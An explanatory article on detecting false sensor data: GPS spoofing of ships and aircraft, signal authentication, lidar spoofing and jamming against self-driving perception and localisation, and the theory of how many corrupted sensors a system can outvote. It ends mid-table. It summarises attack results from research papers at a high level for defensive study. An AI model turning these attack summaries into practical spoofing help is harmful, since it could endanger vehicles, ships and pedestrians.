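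The score measures how badly a reading fits a healthy receiver, not the probability of spoofing. The system can calculate that probability only if it also knows how often spoofing occurs and what spoofed readings look like. Suppose a spoofed receiver is equally likely to report any position within a kilometre of the prediction in either direction. Then a 20-metre jump is about 19 times as likely from a spoofed receiver as from a healthy one. If the prior probability of spoofing is 0.1%, the jump raises it to only about 2%, and a stray error remains the better explanation. If the prior is 5%, the jump raises it to about 50%.

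Location gives some guidance on the prior probability that a satellite position is false. Many of the zones that Raymaker and colleagues mapped persisted or came back, including one in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the 2026 Iran war brought mass interference to the region. A ship's software could reasonably start with more doubt there than in the mid-Atlantic. But the study also found a zone in the Gulf of Mexico that was active on a single day, so a map made the week before would not have included it.

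The same study applied the innovation test on a large scale. Its filter predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and it flagged reports more than 5 km from the prediction, along with speeds above 60 knots and positions on land. The researchers then looked for ships whose positions went wrong at the same time, because one ship's innovation can't show whether the cause is on board or outside. One ship with impossible positions may have a broken transponder or a crew that is hiding something. The sanctioned oil tanker Hyperion, for example, appeared inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route showed nothing unusual. When dozens of unrelated ships jump at once, outside interference is more likely.

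In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method flagged a median of less than 0.1% of vessels, so false alarms seem rare. But it was designed to find large errors that affect many ships, so its count is a lower bound. The count is informative about crude spoofing, though it provides almost no evidence of how often anyone attempts subtle spoofing.

The innovation test can also miss errors that grow slowly. Whenever the filter accepts a reading, it moves its estimate towards that reading, in the example above by 9/25, or 36%, of the innovation. If the false position drifts away from the true one slowly enough, each accepted reading pulls the estimate along, and the next prediction starts from the corrupted estimate. The innovations stay small while the total error grows. A receiver fault that develops slowly can have the same effect.

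### References that do not use satellites

Detecting a gradual error requires a measurement that the satellite signal can't influence. Inertial sensors provide one by measuring acceleration and rotation, from which a computer works out how far the vehicle has moved. But small errors in these measurements accumulate. An accelerometer that reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high puts the position off by 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten, because the error grows with the square of time. Inertial sensors are therefore good at exposing a sudden jump in the satellite position, but after a long enough time, any disagreement with it may come from the sensors' own drift.

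Navigation systems usually correct inertial drift with satellite readings, so the inertial position is no longer independent of them. If the satellite position is false, the correction carries the error into the inertial position. To use inertial sensors as a check, a system has to keep an inertial position that recent satellite readings have not corrected.

A false satellite position doesn't change a ship's radar echoes or what its crew can see. The law firm HFW says crews should navigate mainly by visual observation and radar, with AIS as a secondary tool. The radar display on the Rosco Poplar showed the wrong position for the ship, but the echoes came from real objects around it. The ATSB found that the pilot and bridge team relied solely on GPS to follow the ship's progress and did not keep a proper lookout, so they didn't notice how far they had strayed from the planned track.

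A presentation by the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO describes a case with the opposite outcome. A ship suddenly appeared on a tanker's AIS display and moved realistically, and avoiding it would have meant entering Iranian waters. The crew could tell it was fake because radar showed no echo and they saw nothing through binoculars. Here someone had forged the AIS target instead of the tanker's own position, but the check works in both cases because radar and binoculars don't depend on the forged signal.

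### Signing the signal

A receiver can authenticate a signal instead of estimating how far to trust it. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has offered Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) since July 2025. The satellites add a digital signature to the message that contains their orbits and the time, and a compatible receiver uses a public key to check that the message came from Galileo unaltered. This removes the need to estimate how many spoofers are active, which was the weak point of the probability calculation.

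Galileo's OSNMA service has spread fastest where somebody has a motive to falsify positions. Since December 2025, the tachograph that records driving times in every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to support OSNMA. But the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that the service neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming. It lets a receiver identify messages it can't authenticate, and the receiver then needs another way to find its position.

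A signature also protects only the message, not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to work out its distance from the satellite. If someone records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them elsewhere, the signatures remain valid but the arrival times are wrong.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service is meant to close this gap by encrypting the ranging signal itself. The receiver downloads an encrypted copy of the expected code in advance and records a short piece of the signal. When the satellites release the key, the receiver decrypts the copy and checks whether it matches the recording. *Beyond OSNMA*, a presentation by the EU's space agency, EUSPA, says that a match shows the distance measurement is authentic "under some assumptions". One important assumption is that the true signal reaches the receiver before any copy of it. Because the receiver has to wait for the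 key, the position it authenticates is slightly in the past.

Authentication does not help with a faulty receiver. A GPS unit that malfunctions like the one on the Rosco Poplar can report a wrong position even when the satellite signals are authentic. With full authentication, spoofing would be a much less likely cause of a wrong position, but a navigation system would still need the innovation test and an independent reference to detect faults.

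### False terrain warnings and alarm fatigue

One false signal can cause errors in the navigation display and several other instruments at the same time. According to EconoTimes, ICAO's list of equipment that interference can degrade or disable includes area navigation, the transmitters that broadcast an aircraft's position, terrain-awareness systems, and the synchronisation of communication and surveillance equipment.

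Terrain-awareness systems look up the aircraft's position in a database of ground heights and warn the pilots if the flight path leads into the ground. If the position is false, the system checks the wrong piece of ground. It may warn pilots to climb when they are over open sea, or give no warning near a real mountain. Pilots have reported false terrain warnings after encountering spoofing.

Suppose that 100,000 flights normally produce one genuine terrain warning and nine false ones. A warning is then genuine 10% of the time. If spoofing raises the number of false warnings to 999, only 0.1% are genuine. By the rule for acting on doubtful reports, the pilots should usually still climb. If ignoring a genuine warning is 10,000 times as bad as climbing for nothing, the threshold is about 0.01%, and 0.1% is ten times higher. (A climb into another aircraft's path would of course change the costs.)

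A pilot who has climbed in response to false warnings on several flights has learned to distrust them and may hesitate when a warning is real, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Telling crews to obey every warning is correct by the arithmetic but conflicts with what they have learned, so it is better to reduce the number of false warnings.

Independent measurements can identify some false terrain warnings. An aircraft whose pressure altimeter correctly reads 35,000 feet is higher than any mountain, so a terrain warning there must be false. Nearer the ground, a radio altimeter directly measures height above the surface. But a system that silenced terrain warnings whenever it detected possible spoofing would have the same flaw that silenced the stall warning on Air France 447. It seems safer to suppress the warning only when another instrument rules out the danger, and otherwise to keep it and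 tell the crew that the position is doubtful.

### Jammertest

Testing how equipment responds to false satellite signals is hard outside a laboratory, because transmitting them would endanger other users. But for one week each September, Norwegian authorities broadcast hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks at Jammertest, on the Arctic island of Andøya, while companies and public agencies test their equipment. Simple receivers fail constantly, according to ESA. Map apps place their users in a lake or out at sea, and smart watches show the wrong time.

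Test data has an advantage over data from real incidents because the true position is known. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which a rescue helicopter took off over a Norwegian island while tracking screens showed it making tight, overlapping turns that it never flew. The same year, a team from the Norwegian Metrology Service studied a false signal that strengthened gradually and moved the test site's position on a map into the Norwegian Sea. The team also compared a clock exposed to the interference with a reference clock connected by fibre-optic cable to a receiver outside the test area. The exposed clock slowly drifted from the correct time by nanoseconds. Power grids and mobile networks rely on satellite time, and their operators would not have a misplaced dot on a map to alert them to such an error.

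On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted the new encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers on Andøya and at an ESA laboratory in the Netherlands calculated their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) calls this the first real-world positioning with the Signal Authentication Service. The service still has to go through validation in 2027 before it becomes operational. ESA also tracked signals from its two Celeste satellites in low Earth orbit, and preliminary results indicate that receivers could pick them up even under interference.

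These results are promising, but they come from a short trial in which an agency tested its own designs. Jammertest can measure how a receiver behaves when someone spoofs it, but only for the attacks that the organisers try. Operators otherwise have to guess this part of the observation model. Jammertest can't measure how often attacks occur elsewhere, and it reveals little about crews, since everyone on Andøya expects interference that week. MSCIO recommends that ships practise losing satellite navigation before they enter affected waters, and Haley and Goward want such practice to be routine everywhere.

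## False lidar readings in self-driving cars

A self-driving car uses lidar to detect obstacles and to work out its own position, and researchers have interfered with both uses in experiments. The car has far less time to detect a false reading than a ship's crew has to notice a false satellite position.

Each laser pulse from a lidar travels out and back, so

distance = speed of light × time / 2

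and an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from about 30 metres away. The lidar's detector responds to any light of the right wavelength that arrives while it is waiting for an echo, and a basic lidar can't tell whether that light came from its own laser.

### False obstacles in 2019 and 2020

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues first tried simple patterns of false lidar points on Baidu's Apollo driving software, but none made it detect an obstacle. The points probably covered too narrow an angle for the neural network to recognise a vehicle. The researchers then used their full access to the network to search for patterns it would detect as obstacles, which raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept a stopped car from leaving a traffic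 light.

A year later, *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) explained why this worked. A real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, but the network could mistake a few dozen for one. Detectors learn from recorded traffic, where a car partly hidden behind another returns few points and still counts as a car. They had not learned that a car can be hidden only if something is in front of it. Detectors of all three main designs had this flaw, and false cars fooled them about 80% of the time, even when the researchers used no knowledge of the network's internals. A detector also became easier to fool as its accuracy improved during training.

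### Does the object block the view?

The same paper proposes a defence called CARLO, which checks whether a supposed car blocks the lidar's view as a solid object must. Every echo carries information about the space in front of it. If a beam returns from a wall 40 metres away, nothing solid stood in its path for those 40 metres. CARLO divides the box that the detector has drawn around a car into small cells and calculates

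f = cells that a beam has shown to be empty / all cells in the box

A real car stops most beams at its near surface, so few beams cross the space inside the box and f is low. If the car is false, most beams pass through the box and return from the road or buildings behind it, so f is high. In the study's data, the values for real and false cars did not overlap.

Calculating f takes about 100 milliseconds per car, which is too slow for traffic. CARLO therefore starts with a cruder measure, the share of points in the car's direction that lie behind it. Suppose 200 beams point at the box. If a real car stops 190 of them and 10 pass through its windows, the share is 5%. If someone has forged 40 of the readings and the other 160 beams hit whatever is behind the box, the share is 80%. This measure takes about 5 milliseconds but leaves some cases unclear, because echoes from the ground add noise.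 CARLO calculates f only for those cases, which reduces the average time to 8.5 milliseconds.

CARLO reduced the success rate of the strongest attack the researchers could mount from more than 95% to below 9.5%. The average across attacks of different strengths fell to 5.5%. An attack designed with knowledge of CARLO was no more successful. CARLO also made the detectors slightly more accurate on ordinary data, because its physics-based check removed some of their own mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a vehicle, as well as errors caused by attacks.

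At least 99.5% of the objects that CARLO flagged were false, but the test contained many false cars. If half the cars in such a test are false and CARLO catches 95% of them, this figure implies that it also flags about 0.5% of the real cars. At the same rates on a road where only one car in 10,000 is false, CARLO would flag about 50 real cars for every false one it flags, so a flagged car would be real 98% of the time. By the rule for acting on doubtful reports, the vehicle should still brake. All the real cars that CARLO wrongly flagged were at least 40 metres away, so a flag on a nearby object is much stronger evidence that the object is false. Even so, it seems safer to use f to update the probability that the lidar is being spoofed than to delete the object.

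CARLO can detect false cars because they contain too few lidar points to block the view. Sun and colleagues assumed that an attacker could forge at most 200 points, but researchers have since forged thousands in experiments. A false object dense enough to block the view would pass CARLO's check. CARLO also can't detect an attack that hides a real object, because there is no box to examine.

Adversarial training did much worse. The researchers added false cars to the training data of two detectors, and the attack success rates fell only from 84% to 70% and from 88% to 80%. Accuracy on the hardest real cars, many of them partly hidden, dropped by more than 10%. The networks seem to have become less likely to detect sparse cars in general, without learning what makes a sparse car plausible.

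### What newer lidars resist

The early studies all attacked the same model of lidar. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models, including newer ones with two features that make spoofing harder. Timing randomisation varies when the lidar fires, so an outsider can't predict when an echo is due or place false points accurately. Pulse fingerprinting sends pulses in a pattern and accepts only echoes that match. According to *Navigating Threats*, a survey by Guesmi and Shafique (2024), five of the six newer models have timing randomisation and none of the three older ones do. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, not for security.

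Jamming is harder to stop. It scatters the points at random, which can hide a car or a pedestrian, and timing randomisation doesn't prevent it. Fingerprinting blocked most of the early attempts, but *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a form of jamming that gets past it. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more pulses, and doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which could endanger people's eyes. Using power for authentication also shortens the lidar's range.

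The 2025 study tested jamming on a private road with a person driving the car. At 60 km/h, a detector using a newer lidar without fingerprinting missed a pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. At this speed, the car needs 20 metres to brake, plus 17 metres for each second of reaction time. Earlier experiments on moving targets had not gone above 5 km/h.

When a lidar with fingerprinting was jammed, the detector missed the pedestrian 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. It missed 51% at that range without an attack, so the jamming made no measurable difference there. Between 30 and 40 metres, jamming raised the miss rate from 47% to 87%. Beyond 40 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian every time under attack.

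Jamming does leave an obvious trace, a random scatter of points. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues expect that a car could easily recognise this scatter, and they recommend a fallback such as slowing down. This is a simple case for a sensor-health variable, which would let the car treat the missing pedestrian in a noisy scan as a sensor failure rather than as a reason to keep its speed, as it would if the scan showed open road.

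### Recovering the true echo

A car may also be able to recover lidar readings that jamming has hidden. A lidar normally records the returning light over time, keeps the strongest peak and discards the rest. During jamming, the strongest peak usually comes from the attack, but the weaker true echo is often still in the recording. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the full recording and also compares signals across receivers. Many lidars have several receivers, which measure light from different directions at once. The attacker's light reaches all of them in the same pattern, while true echoes arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances.

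Subtracting whatever the receivers have in common left some attack pulses in place and removed genuine echoes, so the researchers trained a neural network, PULSAR-Net, to mark the parts of each recording that come from an attack. The lidar then deletes those parts and takes the strongest remaining peak. Although the network was trained only on simulated attacks, it recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles in real tests with a stationary lidar and 73% while driving.

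This method works like a cross-sensor consistency check, but within a single instrument. It can reveal hidden vehicles as well as raise an alarm, but more than a quarter of them stayed hidden during driving, so a car would still need to slow down. The method also needs the raw recordings, which most commercial lidars don't make available, so the researchers had to work with a lidar supplier to get them.

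### False positions

A car can work out its position by comparing each new lidar scan with the last one, or with a stored map, and calculating the movement that best lines them up. Software that builds the map as it goes is called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). If enough points are false or missing, the best alignment gives the wrong position.

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) tested lidar spoofing on a moving ground vehicle with three common localisation programs. The estimated positions were wrong by 8.4, 6.1 and 4.2 metres when the attack removed points, and by 4.8, 4.1 and 2.8 metres when it added false ones. On a local road, a car touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 metres.

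Several conditions made the attack easier. The programs relied on lidar alone, and the researchers limited its range to 50 metres so that the scans would contain little to match in parts of the course. In simulation, the attack was much less effective in places with buildings on all sides, because the programs could find the position from the untouched part of each scan. Nagata and colleagues suggested that adding inertial sensors might also help.

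Neither protection held up well in the same group's next paper. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, describe an attack that worked indoors among plenty of features. It pushed the estimated position off by at least 3 metres in nearly all runs. Two of the three programs it fooled already combined lidar with inertial sensors. (The runs processed the same recordings many times with different random settings, so they are not separate attacks.)

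The paper's defence, ISD-SLAM, uses inertial sensors in another way. It keeps a separate estimate of the car's movement by dead reckoning, which adds up the motion measured by inertial sensors or wheel sensors and makes no use of lidar. It then compares this with the movement calculated from the lidar:

D = w₁ × (difference in direction) + w₂ × (difference in speed)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each difference counts. If D exceeds a threshold, the system discards the lidar position and continues by dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts the lidar software and joins the new path to the old one.

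In simulations on two routes that the researchers had not used for tuning, 96% of the alarms were correct and the system detected 97% of the attacks. The paper gives no figure for how much drift ISD-SLAM removes, but its graph shows the position error rising sharply without the defence and growing much less with it. The researchers tested the attack on real equipment but the defence only in simulation.

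ISD-SLAM assumes nobody has interfered with the inertial sensors and the attack is short. An accelerometer that reads 0.001 metres per second squared too high would use up the 0.29-metre margin in about 24 seconds, although wheel sensors can slow this drift. The system also assumes the car kept a constant velocity between the two paths it joins, which would be wrong if the car braked in response to the alarm. The researchers also say good weights are hard to choose for an unknown route. A threshold on D, like the innovation test for satellite positions, may miss an error that grows slowly.

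### Fusion when one sensor dominates

Comparing the lidar data with inertial sensor data exposed the attack, but merging them did not stop it. Merging may have failed because the usual method weights each measurement by one over its variance, so the more precise sensor dominates even when its reading is false. Suppose a lidar measures the distance to a car with a typical error of 0.1 metres and a camera estimates it with a typical error of 2 metres. The weights are 1/0.1² = 100 and 1/2² = 0.25, so the lidar supplies 99.75% of the answer. If a false lidar reading is 10 metres too short, the merged distance is 9.98 metres too short, even if the camera's estimate is exactly right.

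If the lidar and camera both work, their readings should typically differ by √(0.1² + 2²), or about 2 metres. A gap of 10 metres is five times that and would almost never happen by chance. The camera can therefore reveal a false lidar reading, even though it is too imprecise to correct it. Software that only merges the two readings discards this information.

Neural networks can learn the same imbalance. Sun and colleagues tested two designs that combine an overhead or three-dimensional view of the lidar points with a view from the lidar's own position, where it is easier to see what hides what. False cars fooled these designs as often as they fooled the original detector, because the networks relied mainly on the overhead or three-dimensional view. The researchers then built a network that has the same information but must use the lidar's own view to score how likely each point is to belong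 to a vehicle before looking for cars. This reduced the attacks' average success rate to 2.3%, less than half of CARLO's 5.5%, with only a small loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

According to Guesmi and Shafique, sensor fusion assumes that at least one sensor is reliable under most conditions. The car still has to decide what to do when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either the lidar or the camera reports an obstacle, it will usually still brake for a pedestrian hidden from the lidar, but it will also brake for a false obstacle. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it will usually ignore a false one, but it won't brake for a pedestrian hidden from just one sensor. A car that first slows down to check again, as in the earlier lidar example, doesn't have to commit to either rule.

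A nearby car's lidar can serve as a more independent reference. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares scans from neighbouring vehicles to find obstacles that appear in only one vehicle's scan, and adds a controller that keeps the car away from the estimated positions of real objects. This method assumes that attacks usually reach one vehicle at a time and that the neighbours' data can be trusted.

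Researchers disagree about how much sensor fusion protects a car. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues call it far from sufficient, while Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in their survey of sensor attacks, consider it a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. There is little evidence for either view. Researchers had tested only four of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that used fusion.

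### From a false reading to a crash

Even if a false object remains after sensor fusion, it has to last long enough for the tracker to accept it. Trackers also retain real objects that disappear briefly, so hiding one takes a sustained attack too. The survey cites an attack on software that predicts other vehicles' movements, in which sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one. A false obstacle also has to be close enough to require a response, and close objects are the hardest to fake because a real one would return many lidar points.

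The planning software may also limit the effect of the error. Some attacks make a parked car seem about to move, but Apollo doesn't predict the paths of objects that are nearly stationary. It also smooths the tracks of moving objects and, where the lane markings are clear, relies mainly on the lanes to predict where a vehicle will go. An experiment that only connects a detector to a prediction network would leave out these steps. Other errors, such as a misread traffic sign, are dangerous only in particular situations.

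Requiring several detections in a row filters out false obstacles, but it also makes real ones easier to hide. Suppose a lidar produces ten frames a second and jamming has a 50% chance of hiding a pedestrian in each one, independently of the others. If the car brakes after a single detection, the chance that it fails to brake within a second is about one in a thousand. If it waits for three detections in a row, the chance is 49%. If the system could detect the jamming, it could act on a single detection until the jamming stopped.

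An attack's success rate against a detector can overstate or understate the danger. It understates the danger when the detector recovers too late. If the network only detects a pedestrian at 10 metres, the attack has technically failed, but a car travelling at 60 km/h can't stop in time.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also tested a complete vehicle driven by the open-source software Autoware. Without interference, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car. When jamming hid the mock car, the vehicle drove into it. In another test, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

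These tests show that a false reading can affect a car's braking, but the vehicle had an older lidar and travelled at no more than 5 km/h in the first test and 15 km/h in the second. At 60 km/h, a person drove and the researchers measured only the output of the lidar and detector. They think a crash at that speed is very likely, which is reasonable for a car that depends on lidar as heavily as theirs did. Their conclusion applies less to a commercial robotaxi with other sensors and its own countermeasures.

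A more informative test would run the whole vehicle, with its normal sensors and fallbacks, both with and without the attack. It would record whether the car braked, how far it stopped from the obstacle and whether it left its lane. The same car would also need many hours of ordinary driving to show how often its defences make it brake unnecessarily. Such tests matter even more for cars in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, because these cars may have no separate tracker or planner to limit the effect of a false reading. Zhang, Luo and colleagues excluded such cars from their survey.

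## How many false sensors a system can outvote

When a car's lidar and camera disagree, the car can't tell from that alone which one is wrong. A third sensor can settle the question. The A330's computers, for example, drop an airspeed that strays from the other two. But the vote gives the wrong answer if two of the three are false and agree. Control theorists have worked out how many false sensors a system can tolerate if it knows nothing about what they will report, and this limit applies to every defence that works by comparing sensors.

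### The 2M condition

Suppose a system has N sensors, and up to M of them may report anything at all. A list of numbers x(k) describes the true state at time step k, for example a vehicle's position and speed. The state and the readings follow

x(k+1) = A x(k)

yᵢ(k) = Cᵢ x(k) + eᵢ(k)

The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and Cᵢ describes which part or mixture of the state sensor i measures. The sensor's reading is yᵢ(k). The error eᵢ(k) is zero for a good sensor and can be any number for a false one. The system knows A, every Cᵢ and M, but not which sensors are false. *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the true state and the whole model and can coordinate all the false readings.

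The system can be certain of recovering the true state if and only if it could still determine the state after losing any 2M of its sensors. At least one sensor must remain after such a loss, so N must be greater than 2M.

In the simplest case, all the sensors measure the same number. Suppose three of them read 10, 10 and 50. If at most one is false, the number must be 10, because 50 would make two of them false. If two may be false, the number could also be 50. A fourth sensor would not be enough, since the readings could split two against two. With five, at least three are good, so the number that three or more of them report is correct.

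The same reasoning covers any system of this kind. Suppose that without a particular set of 2M sensors, two different states, P and Q, would produce identical readings. If M of those sensors report what they would in state P and the other M report what they would in state Q, the full set of readings fits either state with M false sensors, so the system can't choose between them.

Suppose the condition holds, and two states each explain the readings with at most M false sensors. At most 2M sensors are then false under one explanation or the other. The rest are good under both and are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

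How many false sensors a system can outvote depends on how many of its sensors bear on the quantity being estimated. A vehicle with one position sensor and ten speedometers has 11 sensors but can't tolerate a single false one. Its speed can be calculated from successive positions, but its starting position can't be calculated from speedometer readings, so a constant error in the position sensor is consistent with all the readings.

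Most real machines follow more complicated equations than these, and Chong, Sandberg and Hespanha (2020) extend the result to such machines in *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks*. They prove that N > 2M is enough if an estimator with bounded sensitivity to false readings exists for every group of at least N − 2M sensors. Their algorithm runs an estimator on every group of N − M sensors and compares its estimate with those from the smaller groups of N − 2M sensors within that group. It then chooses the larger group whose estimate differs least from those of its smaller groups. Suppose three sensors read 10, 10 and 50, and one is false. The larger groups are then pairs, and the smaller groups are single sensors. If each estimator simply takes an average, the algorithm chooses the pair 10 and 10, because its average matches both readings, while the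 average of 10 and 50 is 20 away from each.

### Detecting a false sensor without finding it

A system needs fewer sensors to detect a false reading than to identify which reading is false. If N sensors all measure the same number and at most M of them can be false, any false reading causes a disagreement as long as N is greater than M. Two sensors are enough to detect one false reading, but the system needs three to identify it.

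Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, relate this to the codes that protect digital messages. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can correct one error or detect two. When 001 arrives and at most one bit has flipped, the original must have been 000. If two bits may have flipped, the receiver still knows that something went wrong but can't tell whether the original was 000 or 111.

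Detecting that some sensor is false is enough if the system has a safe fallback. The redesigned MCAS has one because it can switch itself off, but an aircraft over an ocean needs enough airspeed probes to identify the false one.

Noise makes both tasks harder, because good sensors also disagree slightly. With three noisy sensors and one false one, Mishra and colleagues run a Kalman filter on each pair and check over a long period whether the pair's readings fit the filter's estimate. The method accepts a pair that passes, even if one of the two is false, because an error that passes this check can add only a little error to the estimate.

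The paper also proves a limit on accuracy. An attacker can make M sensors report only zeros, which removes all their information. No method can therefore guarantee a smaller error than the remaining sensors would give after the most damaging loss of M sensors. The paper's method reaches this limit given enough time, which a car that has to brake within a second may not have.

### Why the search is hard

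The obvious way to find the false sensors is to try every possible set of them. If ten of 21 sensors are false, there are 352,716 sets to try, and if 20 of 41 are false, there are about 269 billion.

Mao and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses a state that never changes, with each sensor measuring a different mixture of many unknown numbers. Finding the fewest false sensors is then the same as finding the solution with the fewest non-zero entries to a set of linear equations, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Checking whether a system satisfies the 2M condition is also intractable in general.

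Recovering the state is easier for many systems. A linear system's motion breaks down into separate patterns, each of which grows, shrinks or oscillates at its own rate. If at least 2M + 1 sensors can each observe a given pattern, each sensor's readings are enough to calculate that part of the state, and a majority vote gives the correct value. Mao and colleagues show that if every pattern has that many sensors, this method recovers the whole state quickly. When no two independent patterns share a rate, the method works whenever recovery is possible at all. The hard cases are systems like the one in their proof, where many patterns share a rate and no sensor can separate them.

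Engineers can also replace the count of false sensors with a measure of the total size of the errors, which computers can minimise efficiently. For sensors that all measure one number, the sum of the absolute errors is smallest at the median, so readings of 10, 10 and 50 give an estimate of 10. *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (Luo, Pajic and Zavlanos, 2019) reports that in more complicated systems this shortcut often labels good sensors as false. The paper's own algorithm labels one sensor at a time as good or false, tries the labellings with the fewest false sensors first, and keeps the others in case it has to go back. It finds the correct set as long as the errors in the false readings are large enough to stand out from the noise.

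The difficulty of the search matters most for power grids and factories with many sensors. For a robot with five sensors, two of them false, there are only ten pairs to try.

### Recovering the state when most sensors are false

*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) presents two methods that can recover the state when more than half the sensors are false. In numerical examples, they succeeded with four false sensors out of six and four out of seven, and one of them succeeded with five out of six. The methods depend on extra assumptions, so these results do not contradict the 2M condition.

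Both assume that there is no noise, that the same sensors stay false throughout and that the system knows M, the maximum number of false sensors. One method calculates the state from each group of sensors that remains after dropping M + 1 of them, then looks for a repeated answer. Suppose six sensors measure one number and read 10, 10, 23, 38, 50 and 71, and up to four may be false. Each remaining group is a single sensor, and 10 is the only value that appears twice. The method finds the correct value here because the four false sensors all give different readings.

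If two false sensors had both read 50, the result would have been a tie. Liu acknowledges that matching false readings can defeat the method but argues that they would be very hard for an attacker to arrange. That may be true of many attackers, but the 2M condition assumes the worst case, in which the attacker knows the system and coordinates the readings. Liu describes the earlier limits as too conservative, but the theorem behind this claim shows only that the true state is in a list of candidates. The system still has to identify which candidate is correct.

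The other method drops only M sensors at a time and keeps the candidates that change over time according to the matrix A. This worked with five false sensors out of six because the false readings in that example did not match any possible motion. False readings that matched a possible motion would pass this check.

Liu's methods are better suited to faults than to attacks, because broken sensors seldom agree unless they broke for the same reason.

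### Common causes

Suppose three sensors each have a 1% chance of being false, a false one is equally likely to show any of 100 values, and true values of 10 and 50 were equally likely before the readings. If the errors are independent, readings of 10, 10 and 50 make 10 about 9,900 times as likely as 50, because 50 is right only if two sensors failed and happened to show the same wrong value. If the first two sensors instead share a part that has a 1% chance of failing, and its failure gives both the same wrong reading, the odds drop to about even. The two matching readings are then no stronger evidence than one.

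Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help much, because some failures can affect all of them at once. If each sensor fails independently 1% of the time, a majority vote fails about 0.03% of the time with three sensors and about 0.001% with five. If one failure in ten instead has a cause that affects every sensor, those figures rise to 0.12% and 0.10%.

Redundant components may share a clock, a power supply or a calibration procedure, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that they may also share software or communications. Neural networks may share training data too. Sun and colleagues created false cars that fooled lidar detectors of three different designs, probably because all three had been trained on similar recordings of traffic, so a vote among them would have repeated the mistake.

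The 2M condition still applies if engineers group the sensors that one event could corrupt and count groups instead of sensors. If at most one group is false at a time, the system must be able to determine the state after losing any two groups. A ship with three satellite receivers and a radar has four sources of position but only two groups. If someone spoofs the receivers, their false readings outvote the radar three to one and the ship accepts the wrong position. Counting by group gives a tie, which a visual bearing on a lighthouse can break.

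This works only for dependencies the engineers know about. A shared power cable appears on a wiring diagram, but a gap that two neural networks share because of their training data may go unnoticed until both fail.

### Trust among robots

A group of robots can see the same object from several places, so it usually has more independent evidence than a single robot does. But a compromised robot can report objects that don't exist or leave out real ones. Several research groups therefore have the system learn how much to trust each robot.

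In Hallyburton and Pajic's intersection system, a central computer uses the lidar points from each unit (a car or a roadside sensor) to work out how far the unit can see in each direction, and so which known objects it should report. If the unit reports an object as expected, the object's trust score rises, and rises more if the unit is already well trusted. If the unit misses an object in plain view, the object's score falls, and so does the unit's own score if other evidence for the object is strong.

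The computer keeps two running totals for each score, α for supporting evidence and β for contrary evidence, and the average trust is α / (α + β). A new unit with α = β = 1 has a trust of 0.5. After nine reports that fit and one that doesn't, each at full weight, its trust is 10/12, or 0.83. Hallyburton and Pajic give contrary evidence extra weight so that a unit loses trust faster than it gains it. If a contradiction counted three times, the unit's trust after the same ten reports would be 10/14, or 0.71.

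Hallyburton and Pajic's 94% reduction in error came from a simulation with one compromised unit out of four. With two compromised, the reduction was still 76%, although the 2M condition would require at least five units. The method probably succeeded because the two compromised units did not consistently support each other's false objects, and Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers would be harder to catch. In another test, one unit left out two real objects. The combined picture hardly changed because other units could see them, but the computer still quickly lowered that unit's trust score. When only one unit can see an object, the computer has nothing to compare its report with.

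*Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, including Pajic, 2026) replaces the hand-written rules with a neural network. The system, NeST-Bayes, builds a graph of robots and reported objects. Its links record whether a robot reported an object in its view or missed it, and whether two robots agree or contradict each other. The network turns each graph into trust scores, which the system adds over time to the same α and β totals. Wang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated scenarios in which 10 to 30% of the robots were compromised.

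They compared it with Hallyburton and Pajic's MATE method and with a system that trusts every robot. The table gives the share of accepted robots that were good and the share of accepted objects that were real.

| Test | Trust everyone | MATE | NeST-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
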